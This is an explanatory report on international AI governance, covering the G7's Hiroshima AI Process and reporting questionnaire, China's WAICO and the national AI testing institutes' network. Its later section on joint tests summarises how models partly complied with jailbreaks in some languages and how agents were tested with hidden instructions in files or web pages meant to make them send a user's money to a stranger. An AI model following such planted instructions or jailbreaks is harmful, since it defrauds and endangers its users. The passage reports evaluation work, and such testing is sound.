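# The G7 and Chinese tracks of international AI governance, and whether they can work together

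## What are the two tracks of AI governance, and who runs them?

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and shared technical practices that governments use to try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence and spread its benefits. No world authority does this job, and two separate efforts have developed since 2023.

One track is run by the Group of Seven (G7): Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Union also taking part. Its main instrument is the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, who can voluntarily report on how they follow it. A network of government testing bodies, formally separate from the G7 but including most of its members, works on how to measure what advanced AI can do. China leads the other track, which centres on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation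 Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026. Whether the two can work together depends partly on what kind of bodies they are, which is not clear from their names.

### 17 June 2026

The two efforts were presented to the press within hours of each other on 17 June 2026. The Chinese government opened a press conference in Beijing at 10 a.m. on a new white paper about global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi promoted WAICO there, though it did not yet exist, and said China welcomed all parties to join, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the state planning agency, said China rejected "closed and exclusive development models".

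About ten hours later, the G7's leaders held a working lunch on AI in the French spa town of Évian-les-Bains. The chief executives of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined the leaders for the lunch, which lasted roughly 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. France had not invited China to the summit, but President Emmanuel Macron spoke to Xi Jinping by phone beforehand, Quartz reported.

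Much of the AI discussion was about access to American models. The week before, the US government had barred all non-Americans from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a US developer, and the company had responded by suspending both models for every customer (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could still use such models (Reuters, in techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

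That evening, Stan called the split "now structural" in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). That is a strong conclusion to draw from one day's news. The lunch produced no binding outcome, as Constantin noted in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), and the sharpest dispute that day was between Washington and its allies.

### Four terms

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The threshold shifts as new models are released, and governments define it differently. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Outsiders may therefore never see exactly where Washington sets the threshold. The G7's digital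 ministers use the term more broadly, for whole systems as well as models. At a meeting in October 2026, they sorted the dangers into two groups. The first covers dangers from the model itself, through security problems or unintended behaviour that could end with people losing control of it. The second covers people misusing a sound model for cyberattacks or for work on chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

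An *AI institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and develops the science of testing. The names vary with political priorities. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, the UK has an AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Canadian and UK governments treat their institutes as natural partners. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026) records their October 2026 promise to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

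An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. A government can make a company switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, as Washington in effect did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. Quartz contrasted American models, which are generally behind paywalls, with Chinese ones, which are frequently free to download. That difference may be shrinking, since participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Chinese firms moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. People use "open" to mean different things, and G7 ministers adopted a document on shared language for AI openness on 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

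A *middle power* is a state with real influence that is neither the US nor China. The term is needed because those two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The US has roughly 75 per cent and China 15, according to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues cite. By this definition, six of the G7's seven countries are middle powers, as are some of WAICO's founders, such as Indonesia.

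### A club, a network and a treaty organisation

The G7 is an informal group with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its presidency rotates among its members (Canada held it in 2025, France in 2026). The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) that the group has no formal powers and mostly coordinates policy and exchanges views. Its agreements are political declarations. Each government decides whether to carry them out under its own law, and no court or inspector checks whether it does.

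The institutes form a technical network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are mostly specialist agencies, and they develop model-testing methods that several countries accept as sound. The UK coordinates the network, which gives it influence over the agenda but no authority over the other members or over AI companies.

WAICO has the most formal structure. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding agreement describes it as an "independent intergovernmental organization" with headquarters in Shanghai. Such a body is normally a legal entity separate from its members, who take on any duties set out in the founding text. Countries that sign usually still have to ratify the agreement at home.

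The organisation is independent on paper, but so far the Chinese government steers it in practice. China proposed the organisation and hosts it, and Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) that China would work with the founding members on the organisation's early operation.

Legal form is a poor guide to how strong either track is. A treaty may place almost no obligations on its parties. The G7 has no legal powers, but it can shift policy in seven large economies if its members mean what they say. Speakers at the July discussion, held a week after the signing, described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Their verdict is provisional, since they spoke anonymously and very early in the organisation's life.

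### Why "G7 institute network" is shorthand

There is no "G7 institute network", although commentators sometimes use the phrase. They usually mean a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published in December 2025, lists these members, and UK AI Security Institute (2026) gives the same ten in its account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. Four of the ten are outside the G7. Germany and Italy, which are in the G7, take part only through the EU.

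The summit volume *G7 France* explains that Canada launched a separate "G7 AI Network" during its presidency to help governments use more AI in the public sector. This network is not involved in testing frontier models.

Ministers have discussed creating a body closer to what the shorthand implies. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online, and the chair's statement listed a dedicated high-level group on frontier AI as one option for closer coordination. The ministers did not decide to create it, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report based on the official translation. The statement also listed the institute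 network, alongside international standards bodies and the OECD, as existing outside work worth drawing on.

No announcement of a G7 group appears to have followed by early December. On 9 November, France and Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a declaration on AI safety and security, the Paris call, together with ten companies and several civil society groups. The signatories look to the existing institute network to make evaluation results more comparable. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) remains open to new endorsements. When it was published, five of the seven G7 countries had not joined, though all seven had ministers in Paris that day for a meeting on foreign policy.

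### Three senses of interoperability

Interoperability is the degree to which rules, standards or test results made under one system can be used in another without being redone. People use the word for three different things, and much of the imprecise talk about "bridging" the two tracks comes from confusing them.

*Technical interoperability* concerns tests and formats. If two laboratories give a model the same tasks, score the answers the same way and record the scores in the same format, each can reuse the other's results. Signatories of the Paris call work towards this by agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format.

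Two countries have *regulatory interoperability* when a developer who meets one country's requirements has already done most of the work of meeting the other's. The G7 leaders called for it in Évian on a narrow subject, the online safety of children. They wanted to replace isolated national regulations with a framework that fits together across advanced economies.

*Institutional interoperability* concerns whether each side has an office with the mandate, security clearances and contacts to exchange information or act jointly. The G7 has trouble with this even internally, because its existing channels for the subject are split among four groups: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of financial cyber experts and one under the foreign ministries. The high-level group that ministers suggested in October would have linked them.

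Any of these can exist without the others. Two laboratories might agree exactly on how often a model helps with a cyberattack while their governments disagree about how often is too often. Governments with nearly identical rules might still have no officials authorised to contact each other. China's foreign ministry hopes to align "governance rules and technical standards", among other things, through WAICO. Those aims cover the regulatory and technical senses, but the ministry did not say how it would achieve them.

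### How the tracks developed

The G7 started earlier, but its attention to AI governance has been inconsistent. Shamir and Khullar complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025) that G7 leaders mostly left the governance of leading AI models out of their discussions at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. China proposed its organisation the following month (on 26 July, according to the state broadcaster CGTN, 2026) and had signatures on an agreement within a year.

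| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The G7 begins the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency | 春夏冬 |
| November 2024 | The institute network forms | UK government |
| February 2025 | Voluntary company reporting under the Hiroshima process begins | 春夏冬 |
| June 2025 | The Kananaskis summit largely passes over frontier AI | Shamir and Khullar |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes WAICO | CGTN |
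| December 2025 | The institute network drops "safety" from its name; the UK becomes coordinator | UK government |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders discuss AI in Évian; Wang Yi promotes WAICO in Beijing | Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Zhao |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states | Tanner and colleagues |
| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO agreement | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
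| 20 October 2026 | G7 digital ministers consider a high-level group on frontier AI | 春夏冬 |
| 9 November 2026 | Six governments, two of them from the G7, sign the Paris call | Prime Minister of Canada |

### Divisions inside each track

The word "track" makes both sides sound more united than they are. In Évian, European leaders spent part of the AI lunch asking the US to share its best models, The National reported in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). On his way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the Anthropic affair showed a need to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. But Canada also welcomed a proposal, made at the lunch by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI.

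G7 members also differ in how much they value the group's own instruments. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, promoted the Hiroshima AI Process at the lunch, but Tanner and colleagues observe that the leaders' published texts did not mention it. National interest is explicit in the institute network too, where CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it. The seven find it easier to agree about China's conduct in other fields. The *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026) condemned Chinese supplies of weapons and components for Russia's war in Ukraine.

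Countries could sign the WAICO agreement without joining a Chinese bloc. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Participants in the July discussion also distinguished Chinese state policy, which stresses using AI across the economy, from the country's AI industry, whose talk of superintelligence closely resembles that of American firms.

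The United States and China, the two largest powers, also deal with each other directly and don't need either track to do so. By mid-July, reporters were already asking the Chinese foreign ministry about a visit Xi might make to the United States in September.

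## What have the G7 governments agreed on advanced AI?

Most of what the G7 has agreed on advanced AI came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began when G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. On 20 May 2023, they told their ministers to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) before the end of the year and to work with the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation in Paris. The suggested subjects included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation, according to a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

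### Principles, a code and a questionnaire

In December 2023 the G7 approved a package built around two documents. The guiding principles set out general aims for responsible AI, and the code of conduct turns them into eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced systems. In shortened form, the code asks a developer to:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
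2. Look for vulnerabilities, and where necessary incidents and misuse, after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what its systems can and cannot do, and what they should and should not be used for.
4. Share information responsibly with other developers, governments, academics and civil society, and work towards reporting incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI according to its risks.
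6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, through watermarks for example, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
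11. Control the data that goes into its systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is voluntary, and it is general enough for very different companies to accept. For instance, the first action calls for a risk assessment before release, but the code sets no level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back.

The code also gave outsiders no way to see who was following it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The G7 settled on a questionnaire at the end of that year. Developers have been able to fill it in since 7 February 2025, and the OECD publishes their answers in full on its website.

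The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the code.

| Section | What the organisation describes | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risk | How it classifies risks and tests its systems | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risk and information security | Mitigations, data quality, privacy, cybersecurity | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
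| 3. Transparency about advanced systems | Published information on capabilities, limits and data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | Internal policies, staff training, incident records | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication | Labels, watermarks and records of where content came from | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment | Work on safety and on reducing harm to society | 1, 8 |
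| 7. Human and global interests | Projects with social or environmental benefits | 9 |

Organisations have to vouch for the accuracy of their answers and report again every year. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

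The OECD can remove an organisation that misses its annual report, ignores a request for more information, or has acted inconsistently with its own answers. Removal is the closest the framework comes to a sanction, but the published rules do not assign anyone to look for such cases.

### The 2026 revision and who reports

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. All answers in the first version were free text. The new version keeps the seven sections but mixes set answers with free text and changes some questions. It separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers newer technology, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

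Fixed answer choices make reports easier to compare than essays did, because readers can count ticked boxes across dozens of companies. But a ticked box shows little about how well a company carries out the practice.

Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round in April 2025, and 春夏冬 counts 31 under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. These are the first batches of responses to two different questionnaires, so the 31 do not necessarily include all of the original nineteen. For example, nine Japanese companies were among the 25 organisations that had reported by May 2026, but only seven were among the 31 in October.

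The May list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. It did not include Meta or any Chinese developer. According to the OECD, the 2025 rules required an organisation to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member, so a Chinese company could not report on the same footing as an American or Japanese one unless China joined the Partnership or adhered to the recommendation.

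Fifty-seven organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it was launched, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By October, the number of reports was a little over half that. The pledge list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. It did not include Anthropic or Google, which had both reported under the first version. The revision was meant to bring in smaller firms and evidently has, but a longer list of participants may provide little information about the few companies whose models worry governments most.

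### The Friends Group

Japan has also gathered support for the process from governments outside the G7. The Friends Group, launched in May 2024, is a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima AI Process (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Supporters*). Joining does not require a government to write the code into law or make its companies report.

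The group has grown steadily. The US think tank Brookings at one point counted 57 countries and one region. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by CAIDP, an advocacy group that takes part in the process, lists 66 countries for March 2026. By August there were 69 countries and the European Union. That total includes the G7 countries as well as Nigeria, Serbia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and other organisations had 52 members in October.

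At a meeting in March 2026, the group announced an action plan of voluntary projects for the following year. Most are meant to spread knowledge, such as a workshop on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework that Thailand's foreign ministry will help run. One project deals more directly with interoperability. It is a study of how the reporting framework fits with national governance frameworks, and how two such frameworks fit with each other. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* lists only three participants in the study: the ministry itself, Singapore's media and communications regulator, and Fayston Preparatory School.

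At the G7 meeting in October 2026, Japan's communications minister, Fujii Hisayuki, described the group as a means of sharing the G7's values with the world, so Japan is not presenting it as neutral ground. Governments that want good relations with both tracks can still join because membership requires so little of them, but that also limits what can be concluded from the total of 69 members.

### The ministers in May and the leaders in June

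The G7's digital ministers endorsed the process in a joint declaration in Paris on 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). They commended the revised reporting framework and called it a key platform for bringing methods of risk assessment and reporting closer together. They welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries. They also promised discussions with members of the institute network and the OECD on making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

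The ministers' wording shows how the politics had shifted. They wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, while the Friends Group still promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They also wrote of a "pro-innovation approach" to AI's risks. They named design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse by malicious actors, but did not mention people losing control of a system.

Even this text took months to negotiate, and CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the ministers "only nodded" to AI's energy use. The copy of the declaration in the University of Toronto's G7 archive has two stray closing brackets in its passages on energy. These may be left over from the negotiations, since drafters often put square brackets around wording that is still in dispute.

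Three weeks later in Évian, the leaders instead gave tasks on frontier AI mainly to financial officials. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has a single paragraph on the subject. Finance ministers and central bank governors are to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors, banks and technology companies. A group of financial cyber experts is to share more information and identify good practice. The leaders also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the relevant G7 groups.

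That statement does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. The omission would mean little by itself in an economic text, but Tanner and colleagues found the same omission across the leaders' published texts. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further pledge from Évian to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models. Leaders can evidently support the aims of the Hiroshima process without naming it.

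After G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, said the group intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks in finance, in which officials would talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

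### The chair's statement of 20 October

The G7's most detailed text on frontier AI in 2026 is a chair's statement, one of its weakest forms of text. France issued it as chair after its minister for AI and digital affairs hosted an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended only the part about protecting young people online. The G7 limited the discussion of AI security to its own members and the OECD, although Kenya and South Korea both belong to the institute network.

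The statement covers more risks than the May declaration. Besides misuse and cybersecurity, it includes unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage to identify, assess and reduce risks, including before a model goes on the market.

The statement's main request is for G7 members to take a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents, according to the Japanese government's provisional translation, which 春夏冬 reports in detail. A government that learns of a serious failure in a model currently has no common G7 definition of an incident to apply and no single G7 office to call, and the statement provides neither. It recommends drawing on existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, with voluntary cooperation from developers and independent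 experts.

Coordination is awkward because the G7's four existing channels bring together different officials. For example, the cybersecurity working group is made up of national cybersecurity agencies, while the Cyber Expert Group brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. The Cyber Expert Group had already issued its own statement on AI in October 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025). A model that could find and exploit flaws in banking software would concern all four channels. The G7 statement suggests the optional high-level group partly to handle such serious, fast-moving cases.

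A chair's statement carries less weight than a joint declaration, though neither creates legal duties. In a joint declaration, ministers write as "we" and every delegation has accepted the text, so a government that later does the opposite breaks its word. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a meeting. Other governments may agree with all of it, but they have not adopted it line by line and can say that a given passage reflects the chair's view.

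The difference is visible in one passage of the October text, where the French presidency, rather than the ministers as a group, recognises that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that their risks and opportunities are therefore global. This doesn't prove that anyone objected, since a short online meeting may have left no time to negotiate a joint text.

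### The Paris call of 9 November

Three weeks later, the Paris call, backed by six governments including France and Canada, repeated nearly the same sentence about borders. Its signatories cited the Hiroshima process and the Évian meeting as groundwork, so the call continues the G7's work with a different set of countries.

The international declaration on AI safety and security is more specific than the G7 texts. Policymakers, researchers and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. Scott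 (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to allow some outside testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce this.

The governments of Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US were not on the list of signatories on 9 November, even though Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (UK), and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (US) signed. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed by the following day.

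A dispute over regulation may explain the gap left by the United States, since a government wary of new rules would find it hard to accept language about national authorities and strict compliance. It does not explain the gaps left by Germany and Italy, which already apply the EU's binding AI law. Some governments may have needed more time, or may have preferred to keep the subject inside the G7.

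### Is a voluntary track worth much?

These arrangements are easy to criticize. Companies don't have to follow the code or fill in the questionnaire, and no government has promised to act on the answers. A developer can also stop reporting at any time and lose only its place on a web page.

The members also disagree about what rules are for. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and regulates them accordingly. The best-known American framework, from the standards agency NIST, is guidance that organisations can use as they see fit to manage risk. The Hiroshima questionnaire does not resolve this difference. The OECD warns participants that a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so even a detailed account of a company's risk management does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act.

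Washington is nevertheless willing to intervene. In June it unilaterally barred non-Americans from using two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. For the other members, this disagreement differed from the one over the AI Act because it concerned their dependence on decisions in which they had no say. Bitter argues that they now intend to pursue both cooperation and technological independence, citing their investment in their own programmes. The "trusted partners" talks in Évian were an attempt to ease the same tension.

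This matters especially for the October request, because a common approach to incidents depends on governments sharing what they know about their own companies' models. Many of the most advanced models are American. If the US government withheld that information, the other six might have little to exchange, even if they agreed on every definition.

Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that it has achieved things a treaty negotiation probably would not have by now. Competing companies have answered the same questions in public, and governments with very different laws have endorsed the format. The OECD also aligned version 2.0 with other widely used risk-management approaches, which should spare companies some duplicated work. A regulator that later wants mandatory reports could start from a tested questionnaire.

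The format is a stronger part of that reply than participation, which has grown more slowly than the pledges suggested, with much of the growth among organisations that do not build frontier models. 春夏冬 similarly argues that a wider membership of the Friends Group does not by itself produce more reports. A common set of questions is still useful when few organisations answer it, provided those few include the frontier companies, so whether Anthropic and Google move to the new version matters more than whether the total passes 50.

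The G7 also has to choose between improving what it has and building something new. 春夏冬 observes that Japan gains from improving what exists, because it can bring a framework it already helps to run, whereas a new institution would reopen the contest over design and leadership. Canada's minister has been exploring building something new.

### The US presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. In their May declaration, the digital ministers welcomed this and looked forward to continued cooperation, but gave no programme. The US does not appear to have made public any plans for the group's work on AI yet.

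The gap matters because the presidency sets the agenda and convenes the meetings. Each presidency since 2023 has advanced the Hiroshima process. Japan produced the code, Italy the reporting framework and Canada a toolkit for small businesses, and France launched version 2.0. The questionnaire could continue through a year of American indifference, since the OECD runs the website and companies can file at any time. The high-level group has no such support, and neither does the safety organisation that, according to the Canadian Press, Canada's minister raised with G7 counterparts in September. Both are still only ideas, and the United States will decide how much of the G7's time they get in 2027.

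## What do the national AI institutes do together?

Governments do the practical work of testing advanced models through a separate network of AI institutes, whatever the United States does with the G7 in 2027. The network has ten members, and China is not one of them. The members have run three joint testing exercises, and in 2026 they published a list of agreed principles and their first guidance document. They have written a good deal about how to test a model but very little about whether any particular model is safe.

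### From Seoul to San Diego

The institutes' network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science, released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry. It first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as chair. The institutes agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing, according to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024). They also set out six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content.

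Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks earlier. The American institute existed because of an order by President Biden, and SIIA, a US trade association, called the institute's future unclear. The institute survived under a new name, CAISI. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

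The network kept its original name for another six months. On 9 December 2025 the UK government announced that members had confirmed the new name at talks in San Diego the previous week. CAISI hosted the talks, but the UK became the network's coordinator.

### What the new name signalled

The UK and US governments explained the change differently. The UK government said that the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI, and that public trust would help people adopt it. NIST was more openly political, saying that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

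Neither explained why "safety" was dropped, but a plausible reason is that it implies a judgement about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Governments that disagree about both can still agree on how to measure a model's accuracy.

The joint tests changed less than the name, because they had been about method from the start, and the first one used school maths problems. The ambition to assess risk together has faded more. In 2024 members planned a shared scientific basis for risk assessments. By early 2026 they had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written by the UK AI Security Institute as coordinator, lists this among the open questions.

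### How a joint test works

The participants first choose a model they can all use, so far usually an open-weight one. They then choose tasks, usually from public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and adapt them.

If the exercise compares languages, the institutes translate the tasks, often by machine first, and native speakers correct the translations. One institute normally runs the main test on its own software, while a few others repeat it or vary the settings. A separate AI model, known as a judge, marks the answers. Speakers of each language mark them too, which shows how far the automated marking can be trusted. The institutes then compare results and publish what they have learned about testing methods.

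| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14, on one benchmark |
| Safeguards across languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts per language | 10 |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | 40 hacking challenges and 13,000 prompts | English, Japanese, Korean |
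| Agents: data leakage and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language | 9 |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | No comparison of languages |

The two strands of February 2025 count as one exercise, as do the two of July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports finding no later exercises as of October 2026.

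### What the tests found

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same maths test. Singapore's institute measured 89.9 per cent, the UK's 94.8 and the American one 96.4. They shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model write. Fixing this raised Singapore's score to 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

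On a reading test, the same model got different scores in different countries, and debugging could not remove the differences. US testers gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. None of these scores is wrong, but if a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the US.

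For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

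The cybersecurity strand was much larger, with 130,000 runs on a French benchmark and 800 on Cybench, a public one. Its main lesson was that the institutes saved time reviewing results by agreeing on prompts and software beforehand, which they had not done in the pilot (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)).

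The third exercise was harder because it tested agents. In the strand on data leakage and fraud, the institutes gave two models simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Some were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were vague or risky and called for care, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with other contacts.

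*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one 23 per cent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, so they are less alarming than they look. An agent could fail by carrying out a fraud, by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools.

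Canada's team found that agents seemed harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that this was because the models were worse at using tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as they improved.

Automated marking also did worse with agents. One judge disagreed with human markers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. They classed one agent's task, moving money out of stolen accounts, as benign. These results come from a single run per model and language, so small differences between languages mean little.

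In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australian and EU institutes tested two models on 119 hacking challenges under different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while most changes to the settings had little effect. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), produced almost no extra successes.

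Faults in the test were a bigger problem than the settings. Seah and colleagues found signs of a technical fault in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may have understated what these two could do.

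### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus from San Diego. Its members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. These are basic rules of good science, and agreeing on them was probably not hard. NIST said the points reflected much of CAISI's own work.

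The first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The network, whose new name is shortened to NAAIMES, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers capability tests in which software marks the answers.

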